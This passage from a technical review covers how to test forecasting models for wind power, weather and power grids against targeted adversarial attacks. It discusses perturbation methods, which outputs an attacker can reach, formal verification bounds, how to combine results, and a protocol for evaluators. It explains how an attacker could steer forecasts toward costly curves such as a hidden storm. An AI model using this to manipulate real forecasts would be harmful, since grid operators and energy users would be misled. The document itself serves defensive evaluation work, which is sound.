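The difference was greater in video games, where the input is an image. In Pong, SA-RL lowered one agent's score from 21 to 20, while PA-AD lowered it to −21, the worst possible score. PA-AD's director only had to choose among a small number of actions, whereas SA-RL had to learn a change for every pixel. The comparison isn't entirely fair to SA-RL, because PA-AD needs access to the agent's internal weights and SA-RL doesn't. SA-RL might also have improved with more training, since both methods had the same number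 of training steps in the games.

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) divides the work the same way for teams of agents. One component chooses which agent to mislead and which harmful action that agent should take. A second step then searches for an altered observation that makes the agent take that action.

An evaluator could build a similar loop for forecasts, in which a director proposes curves, PGD searches for perturbations that produce them, and the resulting decision cost is the director's reward. This should work best when the output is much smaller than the input, as when a model forecasts eight hours of wind power from thousands of wind speeds. For a weather model whose output maps are as large as its input maps, proposing a target would be about as hard as proposing the perturbation.

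### The case for attacking the cost directly

An evaluator could do without a target and look for the input change that costs the user the most:

maximise C(a\*(f(x + δ)), y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

In theory, no targeted attack within the same budget can do more damage than the direct attack. The direct attack also doesn't waste effort on targets that the model can't output. Kortmann and Cramer's mirror attack had this problem in summer, when solar power strongly shapes the day's prices. The attack had difficulty inverting that shape, and the factory still saved money at the largest budget.

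Real attacks are not perfect, however, and the direct attack often has no gradient to follow. In the factory example, the cost stays the same until the third price drops below the first, so PGD would have no direction to follow. With an explicit target of €50 for that hour, every step that lowers the forecast price brings it closer to the target. Smoothing the cost also helps, but the evaluator then needs a suitable approximation for each planning problem.

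With an explicit target, the evaluator can also check plausibility, including by having an expert look at the curve, before spending computing time on the attack. A direct attack can produce a forecast that no one would act on, which makes the calculated damage meaningless. Adding the plausibility rules as constraints would help, but an expert's judgement is hard to write as a formula.

Explicit targets also make it easier to compare models. The most harmful target depends on the user's decision and the true outcome, so an evaluator can use the same one for every model. Suppose the energy producer tests two forecasting models with the target of 70 MWh. If an attack moves one forecast to 68 MWh and the other to 55 MWh, the producer would lose €1,080 with the first model and €300 with the second. A direct attack would also give a cost for each model, but a low cost could mean either that the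 model is robust or that the attack did not identify high forecasts as the expensive ones.

Evaluators with enough resources should run both the direct and the targeted attacks. If the direct attack harms the user more than any of the targeted attacks, the target set is incomplete. The evaluator can then check whether the forecast from the direct attack is plausible and, if so, add it to the target set for testing other models.

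## Which targets can the model be made to output?

Several of the attacks described so far missed their targets. Deng and colleagues could hardly bring a rainfall forecast closer to record-breaking rain, and Kortmann and Cramer had trouble inverting summer price curves. A failure like this can mean three different things:

- The model is robust, and no permitted change moves its output far in any direction.
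- The attacker can move the output a long way, but no permitted input leads to this particular target.
- A permitted input does lead to the target, but the attack's search missed it.

A failed attack should reassure an operator only if it failed because the model is robust. If only that target is out of reach, the model might still be made to output a similar one, and if the search was weak, a better attacker could reach the same target.

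Generated targets make these cases harder to tell apart. Someone who draws four curves by hand can investigate each failure, but a generator might produce a thousand curves for every forecast without using any information about the model, and averaging the results then hides the individual failures. Schmalfuss and colleagues note that it is unclear whether an optical flow network can output a given target.

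They also describe an earlier attack on optical flow whose design makes its search weak. It takes N steps of size ε/N, so an input value reaches its limit only if it moves in the same direction at every step. The attack stops after the last step, so it cannot adjust the changes near the limit.

### A linear picture of the attainable outputs

The attainable set contains every output f(x + δ) that the attacker can produce within the budget. For small changes, it is roughly the set of all

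f(x) + Jδ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where J is again the Jacobian, the table of sensitivities.

Suppose a small model forecasts a wind farm's output at noon and at 1 pm from two inputs, and the attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. The rows of J are (1, 0) for noon and (0.9, 0.1) for 1 pm, so

change at noon = δ₁

change at 1 pm = 0.9·δ₁ + 0.1·δ₂

The table shows what three targets would require.

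| Change at noon | Change at 1 pm | Required δ₁ | Required δ₂ | Attainable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| +0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | No |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −1.9 | No |

Both forecasts depend mainly on the same input, so they rise and fall together. To push them apart by 0.2, the attacker would have to change the other input by 19 times the limit.

An evaluator who tests each hour separately will find that either forecast can move up or down by 0.1. On a graph with one axis per hour, these ranges form a square, but the attainable outputs fill only a tenth of it, in a thin strip along the diagonal.

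The score for a targeted attack can therefore depend heavily on the target's direction. If the target raises the noon forecast and lowers the 1 pm forecast, the best attack (measured by squared error) closes only 5% of the distance to the target. The deformation robustness score from the wind power study would then be 0.94, where 1 means very robust. If the target is equally far from the clean forecast but raises both forecasts, the score is 0.

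The opposing target is out of reach under this linear approximation. It needs the difference between the two forecasts to change by 0.2, but that difference changes by 0.1·δ₁ − 0.1·δ₂, which can't exceed 0.02. The same check works for any weighted sum of outputs. The sum can change by at most ε times the total of its absolute sensitivities to the inputs, so a target that needs a larger change is unattainable. Balda and colleagues use this reasoning to prove when a linearised attack on a classifier has no solution.

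For an eight-hour forecast, computing J takes eight gradient calculations. The evaluator can then check each target with a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. Finding the largest possible movement is harder, even with the linear approximation. Balda and colleagues show that this problem is NP-hard when each input value is limited, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The change that moves the forecast most sets every input to its upper or lower limit, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each additional input.

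The linear check is impractical when the output is large. For a model that turns one 680 by 480 colour image into another, Balda and colleagues estimate that J contains about 800 billion numbers.

### How well does the linear picture hold?

Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, built an untargeted attack directly on this approximation.

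The attack first computes J and finds the input change with the largest effect under the linear approximation. For several ways of measuring the size of a change, a formula gives this input change directly. For example, if the budget limits each input separately and only the largest output error counts, the attacker picks the output with the highest total sensitivity and moves every input to its limit in the direction that raises that output. The opposite change has an equally large effect under the linear approximation, so the attacker runs the real network on both and keeps the more damaging one.

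Gupta and colleagues tested the attack on networks that predict a power plant's output, red wine quality, the age of abalone (a shellfish) and flight arrival times. It moved the predictions at least twice as far as random noise of the same size on all four datasets, and more than ten times as far for abalone.

The results also suggest that the linear approximation was accurate at these budgets. Doubling the budget raised the average shift from 0.36 to 0.72 for abalone, from 0.12 to 0.21 for wine, and from 0.0118 to 0.0240 for flights. Refining the solution with projected gradient steps improved it only marginally. However, each of these networks has a single output, so the experiment tests how well the approximation predicts a shift in that output, but not whether it predicts which combinations of outputs are possible.

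The attack can also be restricted to the inputs an attacker controls. Gupta and colleagues point out that optimising only those inputs from the start gives a stronger result than computing the full attack and then cancelling the changes to the other inputs. An attacker who controls fewer inputs can also reach fewer targets. If the attacker in the two-hour example controls only δ₁, the change at 1 pm is always 0.9 times the change at noon, and the strip shrinks to a line.

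At larger budgets, the approximation can wrongly classify a target as reachable or unreachable. An evaluator can check a "reachable" result by running the model on the input that the linear program returns, but an "unreachable" result is only a prediction, because the network may behave differently from the approximation further from the original input.

### Do more outputs make a model easier to attack?

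Choi (2025), in *Does Knowing More Make You Easier to Trick?*, proposes studying this question with linear models, for which the best attack can be calculated exactly. One model predicts a single value and the other predicts two. The attacker wants to change the first value to a chosen number without changing the second.

Choi hypothesizes that learning related outputs together makes a model more accurate but less robust. If so, the extra outputs may give an attacker more ways to manipulate the model. Greater robustness would instead suggest that such a model learns more broadly from the data, which helps it withstand altered inputs. The proposal contains no results yet.

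In the two-hour example, an attacker who has to keep the 1 pm forecast unchanged can raise the noon forecast by only 0.011, compared with 0.1 if noon were the only output. An attacker who doesn't care about 1 pm can still raise noon by the full 0.1, so the second output protects the first only if the attack has to control both. It would take an experiment to tell whether training on both outputs also changes the sensitivities in J.

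Choi plans to relate robustness to two properties of the model's weight matrix, which serves as J for a linear model. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the outputs can move, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input change. Some methods for predicting several outputs deliberately limit the rank. If the rank is one, two forecasts always move in a fixed proportion, so an attacker can reach almost no targets but could still move both forecasts far if the spectral norm is high.

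### Proving that a target is out of reach

A successful attack proves that the model can be made to output a target, but ruling a target out requires formal verification, which uses mathematical bounds to cover every permitted input at once. The set of attainable outputs therefore contains every output that attacks have reached, and may also include others that verification has not ruled out.

The most common verification methods enclose the network between two linear functions. In the notation of *Closing the Loop* (2026), they find matrices W and vectors b such that

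W_low·x + b_low ≤ f(x) ≤ W_up·x + b_up for every permitted x

The method carries the bounds exactly through the network's linear layers. At each nonlinear unit, it replaces the curve or kink with straight lines above and below it, which keeps the bounds valid but makes them looser. According to *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025), the bounds can become too loose to use for larger models.

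Branch and bound tightens the bounds by splitting the problem into cases. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so splitting on the sign of its input makes it linear in each case. The tool computes new bounds for both cases and keeps splitting until it has an answer or runs out of time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to run attacks during this process. When the best value an attack has found is close to the proven bound, the evaluator knows that no attack could do much better. Bounds alone leave many cases undecided, so *E-Globe* (2026) uses a stronger optimiser to find attacks that come closer to the bound.

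For a target yₐ and a tolerance τ, the evaluator would ask the tool for a δ within the budget such that

|f(x + δ)ₕ − yₐₕ| ≤ τ for every hour h

The tool finds one, proves that none exists, or returns no answer. It has to consider the hours together, because separate limits of ±0.1 for noon and 1 pm would not rule out the opposing target.

Checking different tolerances shows how close any attack could get to the target. If projected gradient descent ends 0.25 from the target and a tool proves that no permitted input brings the output within 0.20 of it, a better search could get at most 0.05 closer.

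### What verification tools can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools, including three sets of regression problems:

| Task | Problems | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 62 | 62 |
| Database and video streaming systems | 194 | 194 |
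| Operating a power grid | 69 | 68 |

Seven tools solved every aircraft problem, but the robustness questions in that set allow changes to only 2 to 16 inputs. The networks for databases and video streaming each have a single output.

The power grid problems offer some evidence that weak searches miss violations. The designers adjusted the problems so that a simple version of projected gradient descent would find no violation of the grid's limits. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved that 62 of the 69 had none but found violations in six. An evaluator who relied on the simple attack would therefore have been wrong about at least six problems, or about 9%.

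The competition allows at most six hours for each set, or about five minutes per power grid problem. At that rate, checking a thousand targets for a single forecast could take three and a half days. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid example of a violation, although α,β-CROWN did so only once in more than 3,000 problems.

#### How tight are the bounds?

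Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, measured the gap between what attacks can achieve and what proofs can rule out, which a yes-or-no result doesn't show. They studied networks that estimate the cheapest way to run a power grid. The networks have three hidden layers of 75 to 250 units each, and the grids have 57 to 793 connection points.

The researchers looked for the largest amount by which a predicted generator output could violate its limit. α,β-CROWN can only test whether the violation stays below a given threshold, so they ran it repeatedly, lowering the threshold after each proof and raising it after each counterexample or timeout. The final upper bound on the violation is always proven, but it may be far too high if the tool often timed out.

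The table compares these limits with the worst violations in 5,000 test cases, for networks that predict the grid's voltages. Values are multiples of a reference power.

| Connection points | Ordinary training, worst in tests | Ordinary training, proven limit | Training with bounds, worst in tests | Training with bounds, proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
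| 300 | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

With ordinary training on the largest grid, the proven limit is about 5,000 times the worst violation in the tests, so it rules out very little. Giraud and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on a quickly computed version of the limit. This cut the limit to about six times the worst violation in the tests, and to 1.6 times on the 118-point grid. On the largest grid, the penalty made training take 42% longer and the predictions match local electricity demand less well.

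The test cases are random demand patterns, so a deliberate attack would probably find larger violations, closer to the proven limits. The proofs also cover a wide range of inputs, with each demand between 60% and 100% of its normal level. A perturbation budget usually allows a much smaller range, which should lower the limits. When Giraud and colleagues narrowed the range, nearly all the limits fell close to zero for networks that predict generator settings directly. For the networks in the table, large limits remained even over very small ranges, because the generator outputs come from a further nonlinear calculation. Wind power forecasts are direct outputs, which makes them better suited to verification.

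The wind farm LSTM, with eight adjustable inputs and 32 units in each part, may be small enough for these tools. The CNN, with 34 layers and 42,500 wind speeds per hour, is harder for them. The best tool in the competition solved 89% of the problems for an image classifier with 19 layers and 12,288 inputs, but the classifier's developers had used similar bounds to train it.

*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) argues against using verification to decide whether to adopt such models, on the grounds that it is computationally demanding and too pessimistic, since the worst case is often orders of magnitude worse than the average. This objection is reasonable when inputs arise naturally and the worst ones are rare, but it is weaker when there is an attacker, who would look for the worst ones.

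### Testing the attack when proof is impossible

If a model is too large to verify, an evaluator can still test the search on targets that are known to be attainable. The evaluator can, for example, choose a permitted perturbation δ, run the model on x + δ, and use the output as the target. If projected gradient descent starts from the original input and often misses such targets, its failure to reach other targets is weak evidence that the model can't output them.

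Random values of δ give targets that are close to the clean forecast and that almost any attack could reach. Forecasts from earlier attacks, perhaps with a different method or starting point, make a harder test.

Verification researchers test their tools in a similar way. One set in the 2026 competition contains networks with hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, while PyRAT, which came third overall, found seven.

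### Should attainability decide which targets to test?

Running 100 rounds of projected gradient descent on 1,000 eight-hour targets takes 100,000 gradient calculations per forecast, while the linear check needs eight, plus a small linear program for each target. An evaluator could use the time saved to attack more forecasts or try harder to reach the targets that seem possible. Removing impossible targets would also prevent failed attacks on them from being mistaken for robustness.

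A robust model should resist harmful targets. If the evaluator keeps only attainable targets, every good attack succeeds, and the model looks completely vulnerable however few targets remain. Adversarial training would seem to achieve nothing, because the test would no longer include the targets that training made unattainable.

A set of targets fitted to one model is also an unfair test of another. Suppose a second model has the rows (1, 0) and (−0.9, 0.1), so its 1 pm forecast falls when its noon forecast rises. An attacker can move the two models' forecasts equally far, but in different directions. If the evaluator selects the target that raises both forecasts because the original model can output it, the original scores 0 and the second model scores 0.94. The opposing target reverses the scores.

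The evaluator should therefore choose targets by how plausible and harmful they are, use the same set for every model, and consider attainability only when deciding how much effort to put into each target. A target that verification has ruled out needs no further attacks, but it stays in the results as one the model resisted. A target that only the linear check has ruled out should still get an occasional full attack, in case the approximation is wrong.

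## How should results over many targets be combined?

A test with 1,000 targets produces 1,000 results for each forecast, and how an evaluator combines them can change which of two models looks safer. The choice of targets also matters, because a summary can't show a weakness that none of the targets tests.

### What a larger target set buys

Suppose an attacker can make a wind power model forecast a false sudden dip but little else, and dips make up 10% of the realistic targets. If an evaluator draws n targets at random, the chance that none of them is a dip is

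(1 − 0.1)ⁿ

The evaluator misses the weakness 66% of the time with four targets and 0.5% of the time with fifty. To have a 95% chance of including at least one target of a given type, the evaluator needs 29 targets if the type makes up 10% of the total and 299 if it makes up 1%.

The attack also has to work on the dips it encounters. If it works on only half of them, a test with fifty targets will miss the weakness about 8% of the time.

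By the same arithmetic, if attacks on 50 random targets all fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the attack would reach less than about 6% of the targets the generator produces. With 1,000 targets and no successes, the limit falls to 0.3%.

None of this applies to hand-picked targets, because a person's choices aren't random draws. An expert who suspects a problem with dips will include one right away, but an expert who thinks in terms of ramps could draw fifty curves without a dip. So nobody can calculate the chance that the four curves in the wind power study would have missed a particular weakness.

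The guarantee holds only for the mix of targets the generator produces. If the generator makes dips ten times too rare, a set of fifty targets has a 61% chance of containing none. Near-copies also don't count as separate draws. Deng and colleagues used thousands of temperature targets, but all had the same shape, so they cover little more than one type. It is safer to generate a fixed number of each type the evaluator can name in advance, though random draws are still useful for types nobody thought of.

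### Attempts at the same target

An evaluator may attack each target with several methods or from several starting points. An attacker needs only one of these attempts to work, so the evaluator should keep the most successful attempt on each target before combining results across targets.

Averaging over attempts can make a model look much more robust than counting only the most effective ones. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, present AURORA, a tool that scores classifiers from 0 (not robust) to 100. A model that detects network intrusions scored 65 when they averaged over four attack methods, and 13 when they used the most effective method for each goal. One of the four methods never changed a prediction. Adding more such methods would have raised the average further without making the model any safer.

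The number of attempts also has to be the same for every model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a language model to comply with harmful requests. The study reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it used the best of 392 responses for its own method and a single response for the rival. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

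Random restarts can have the same effect in a test of a forecasting model. If each start has an independent 10% chance of reaching a target, an evaluator who uses one start will report a 10% success rate, and one who uses twenty will report 88%.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity. That quantity depends on what counts as success, what goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack. For a forecasting model, the tolerance defines success, the distribution of targets describes the attacker's possible goals, and the budget and number of attempts are the conditions. Two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities.

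### What each summary shows

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on the same 100 targets, each 0.30 away from both models' clean forecasts. The attack always leaves model A's forecast at 80% of its original distance from the target. It leaves model B's forecast at 90% of that distance for the 90 ramps but only 10% for the 10 dips.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Question it answers | What it hides |
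|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean share of the distance left | 80% | 82% | How close does the attack get on average? | Severe weakness to a few targets |
| Smallest share left (worst case) | 80% | 10% | How close can it get if the attacker picks the target? | Whether one target is this bad or many |
| 5th percentile of the share left | 80% | 10% | How close does it get for the worst 5% of targets? | Anything rarer than that |
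| Targets reached to within 0.05 | 0% | 10% | How often does the attacker get the chosen curve? | Near misses |

Model B looks slightly more robust on the mean and much less robust on everything else.

The worst case is the natural summary when the attacker can choose the target, but it can never improve as the evaluator adds targets. A worst case over 1,000 targets is therefore not comparable with one over four. A single faulty target can also determine the worst case.

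A low percentile is less sensitive to faulty targets, but the cut-off matters. At the 20th percentile, model B leads again, with 90% of the distance left. Averaging the results beyond the cut-off can make its exact position matter less. Financial analysts call this average the conditional value-at-risk. For the worst 20% of targets, it is 80% for model A and 50% for model B. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) lists it among the measures that researchers have used to train more robust models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training models to withstand most changes to the input instead of all of them, as a compromise between average and worst-case performance. Both works are about perturbations. Ignoring the worst 1% of random perturbations may be reasonable, but the compromise is harder to justify for targets because an attacker would look for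 the worst 1%.

Results can be summarized with percentiles over forecasts as well as over targets. Heinrich and colleagues report that after adversarial training, at least three quarters of the wind power CNN's forecasts had a TARS above 0.55 for each of the four target curves, but attacks on some individual forecasts still succeeded. Reporting the 1st percentile would have shown how low TARS fell in the worst cases.

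The share of targets reached is the easiest figure to explain to a grid operator, but it depends on the tolerance. The attack on model B ends 0.03 from each dip, so a tolerance of 0.02 would change its result from 10% to zero. If an attack counts only when a classifier also judges the forecast believable, the classifier's mistakes affect the result too. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two systems. An automated judge that is 80% accurate on both could produce measured success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

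Averages over several types of target can be almost meaningless. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues on UniTS, PGD covered 45% of the distance to a flipped forecast, but the mean of the seven PGD scores given earlier is about −131%, which would suggest that nobody can steer the model at all.

The result also depends on whether the scores are combined before or after averaging. Heinrich and colleagues compute TARS for each forecast and then average. For the low band on the CNN without adversarial training, this gives 0.10, whereas combining the average DRS (0.59) with the average PRS (0.12) would have given 0.20. Many forecasts probably did well on one score and badly on the other, and averaging first hides this.

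#### Can the attacker force every answer?

When a model has a finite list of answers, an evaluator can measure how often separate attacks can force every wrong answer for a record. Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *JevBreak*, say the attacker has full control of such a record. They tested seven models that pick from a fixed set of options, such as the queue for a customer complaint, and targeted every wrong option for each of 240 records.

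The model clef gave the attacker's chosen answer in 69% of attacks, compared with 57% for the model strands-2B. But the attacker had full control of 38% of clef's records and 40% of strands-2B's. This two-point gap is well within sampling error, so it is safer to conclude that the models are about equal on full control despite their different success rates. Full control also depends on how many options a record has. For JEV 1.14, the attacker had full control of 20% of all records but only 2 of the 105 with at least six options.

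A forecasting model has too many possible wrong curves to list, so nobody can measure whether an attack has full control over it. Requiring the attack to reach every target in a sample doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the sample size. An attack that reaches each target with an independent probability of 90% will reach all of them 35% of the time with ten targets and 0.5% of the time with fifty.

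### Results over a range of budgets

All these summaries use a single perturbation budget. To see how they change, the evaluator can find the smallest budget εᵢ at which an attack reaches each target i, and plot

reached(ε) = (number of targets with εᵢ ≤ ε) / (number of targets)

Curves for two models can cross. For example, an attacker might reach 5% of targets on the first model and 10% on the second when each wind speed can change by up to 0.5 m/s, but 60% on the first and 15% on the second when the limit is 1 m/s.

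Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that this happens often with image classifiers. When they varied the budget beyond RobustBench's standard value, all ten ImageNet models they compared moved at least two places in the ranking for one type of budget. They propose ranking models by the gap between each model's curve and the best result any model achieves at each budget. This avoids choosing one budget, but the ranking then depends on which models are compared and gives weight to budgets that may be unrealistic for the application.

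Another option is the area under the curve. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that for classifiers this area depends on accuracy before the attack, so it doesn't fairly compare models that differ in that starting accuracy. With targets, the equivalent problem is that some clean forecasts are already within the tolerance, so the curve starts above zero before any attack.

A curve of this kind should never fall, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. When PGD does worse with a larger budget, as it sometimes did in tests by Zhang and colleagues, the evaluator should keep the better result from the smaller budget.

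### The effect of the starting distance

Relative scores depend on the target's initial distance from the forecast. The table shows an attack that moves the forecast 0.15 directly towards each of two targets.

| Distance before | Distance after | Share covered | DRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 50% | 0.37 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 25% | 0.72 |

The model moved equally far in both cases, but it looks much more robust with the distant target. An evaluator could raise a model's average DRS just by using a generator that produces more extreme curves.

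Ratios cause similar trouble when the starting value is very small. In the untargeted tests by Zhang and colleagues, PGD increased the TimesFM model's error by about 30 times its original size on US births and 15 times on data from a cloud computing service. But the cloud forecast got much worse in absolute terms. Its error rose from 91% of the average value to about 1,400%, while the births error rose from 2% to about 60%. The researchers recommend plotting absolute errors alongside the relative score for this reason.

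Comparing models is also difficult because a shared target is rarely the same distance from every model's clean forecast. Suppose the target is 0.60 of capacity, one model forecasts 0.30 and another 0.45, and an attack raises both by 0.15. The attack reaches the target only on the second model. That model is more dangerous for a grid operator worried about that exact forecast on that day, but the result is a misleading measure of how easily the models can be pushed, since both moved by the same amount. Grouping targets by their distance from the clean forecast makes the comparison fairer, provided each group has enough targets.

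### Weighting by likelihood or harm

A plain average gives every target the same weight, so the result depends on how often the generator produces each type of target. The table shows an invented example with two types.

| Type | Share of generated targets | Share the attack reaches | Loss if reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | 90% | 10% | €300 |
| Hidden storm | 10% | 60% | €6,000 |

The attack reaches 15% of all targets, or 35% if both types count equally and 44% if each target counts in proportion to its loss. An attacker who wants to cause losses would ignore these averages and hide the storm, because the expected loss is then €3,600 instead of €30.

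Weighting each target curve by how often it occurs in real weather is risky, because the evaluator needs to know how likely an attacker is to choose the curve, not how likely the weather is to produce it. Weighting by harm is closer to what an attacker wants, but an attack can miss its target and still do a lot of harm. It is better to calculate the harm from decisions based on the forecast that the attack actually produced.

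An evaluator who is unsure what the attacker wants can assign probabilities to several goals. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) do something similar for defence in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*. They train a model against a probability distribution over the ways an attacker might change the input, rather than against a single worst-case attack. The distribution can depend on the model, since an attacker with access to the model would adapt to it.

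Their tests include two regression tasks. On wine quality, PGD raised an undefended model's error from 0.75 to about 15. The error under attack was 6.5 with conventional adversarial training and 1.1 with training on a mixture of attacks. The conventional training used only single-step attacks, so it is a fairly weak comparison.

Arce and colleagues model changes to the input and don't assign weights to targets, but an evaluator could adapt the idea:

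P(target) = Σ P(goal) · P(target | goal)

A weighted average of the results would weight each attacker goal, such as making wind power look scarce, by its probability in the threat analysis. A generator would produce the target curves for each goal. The probabilities are guesses, so the evaluator should recompute the average with different ones. If the ranking of two models changes, the average can't show which is safer.

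Implausible targets need separate treatment because counting them as failures can make a model look more robust than it is. AURORA reduces the weight of successful attacks whose altered inputs are unrealistic, so one method's 82% success rate counts as only 0.12%. With this weighting, the intrusion detector scored 83 against unrealistic attacks and 65 against realistic ones. Silva and colleagues warn that a user could mistake the 83 for robustness. The same could happen with targets. Suppose 40 of 100 targets are implausible, and the attack reaches all 40 and 30 of the other 60. Counting the implausible successes as failures gives a success rate of 30%, while removing those targets gives 50%, the correct rate for plausible targets.

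### The cost of many targets

The wind power study used eight hand-picked goals and ran 100 rounds for each, so every forecast took 800 gradient calculations. Using 1,000 targets for each hourly forecast in half a year of test data would take about 440 million.

A million gradient calculations are enough for 10,000 attacks, which could be 1,000 targets on each of 10 forecasts or 50 targets on each of 200. Using more forecasts is usually better, because a weakness may appear only in certain weather and results from the same forecast tend to be similar.

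Evaluators can also stop an attack once it reaches the target and use the time saved on attacks that are still making progress. Scionis and colleagues measure computation by the number of passes through the model and divide a fixed total among several attacks. Some of the attacks they selected needed only 100 to 200 of the 1,000 passes allowed, because continuing rarely helped. Slower attacks aren't necessarily stronger. In the AURORA tests, one attack changed 89% of the intrusion detector's predictions in 0.17 seconds, while another took seven minutes to change 9%.

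A network that takes the target as an input and produces the perturbation in one run could save more computation. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) presents one for image classifiers, called CD-MTA. It receives the image to alter and an example of the target class, and learns to make the classifier's internal response to the altered image resemble its response to the example. It needs no retraining for a new class.

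Gonçalves and colleagues trained the method on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 800. In one setting, it produced the intended class 63% of the time on the classifier used in training, compared with 43% for the best earlier method. On eight other classifiers, its success rate ranged from 4% to 41%.

A version of CD-MTA for forecasts would take a curve instead of an example image. CD-MTA missed its targets so often that a failure by this version would not be evidence of robustness, but it could work as a first pass. If it reached 60% of 10,000 targets, the evaluator would need to run PGD on only the remaining 4,000. This is worthwhile only if it saves more compute than training the network uses, and the evaluator would probably have to repeat the training for each forecasting model.

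### A protocol for testing many targets

1. **Define the question.** State who the attacker is, which inputs they can change, the range of budgets, and how close a forecast must come to count as reaching the target. Choose any weights now.
2. **Generate targets by type.** Produce a fixed number for each known type, such as ramps, dips and shifts in timing, and add random draws from the generator. Spread them over many days and kinds of weather.
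3. **Remove unsuitable targets.** Discard implausible ones, and any that lie within the tolerance of a tested model's clean forecast. Discard them for every model, so that the set stays the same, and report how many were lost at this step.
4. **Fix the set before the first attack.** An evaluator who adds targets after seeing the results may search harder for weaknesses in one model than in another. Developers shouldn't see the exact targets in advance, because they could train their models to resist those and nothing else.
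5. **Attack every model in the same way.** Use the same targets, methods, rounds and restarts. Birur and colleagues, for example, used the same 990 pairs of record and wrong answer for all seven of their models. Keep the best result for each target, and check the search on targets that the model is known to be able to output.
6. **Report results by target type.** For each type, give the number of targets, the distances before and after the attack, the share reached at each budget, the worst case and the decision cost. Include targets that verification has ruled out, as ones the model resisted.
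7. **Estimate the uncertainty.** Recalculate the results many times on random selections of whole days, drawn with replacement. Selecting individual targets would make the results look too precise, because targets from the same day aren't independent.
8. **Combine types only if a decision requires it.** Use the weights from step 1, and print the separate results next to the combined score.
9. **Save new discoveries for the next version.** If a direct attack on the decision cost finds a harmful forecast that the set lacks, report it separately. Add it to the next target set and test every model on it again.
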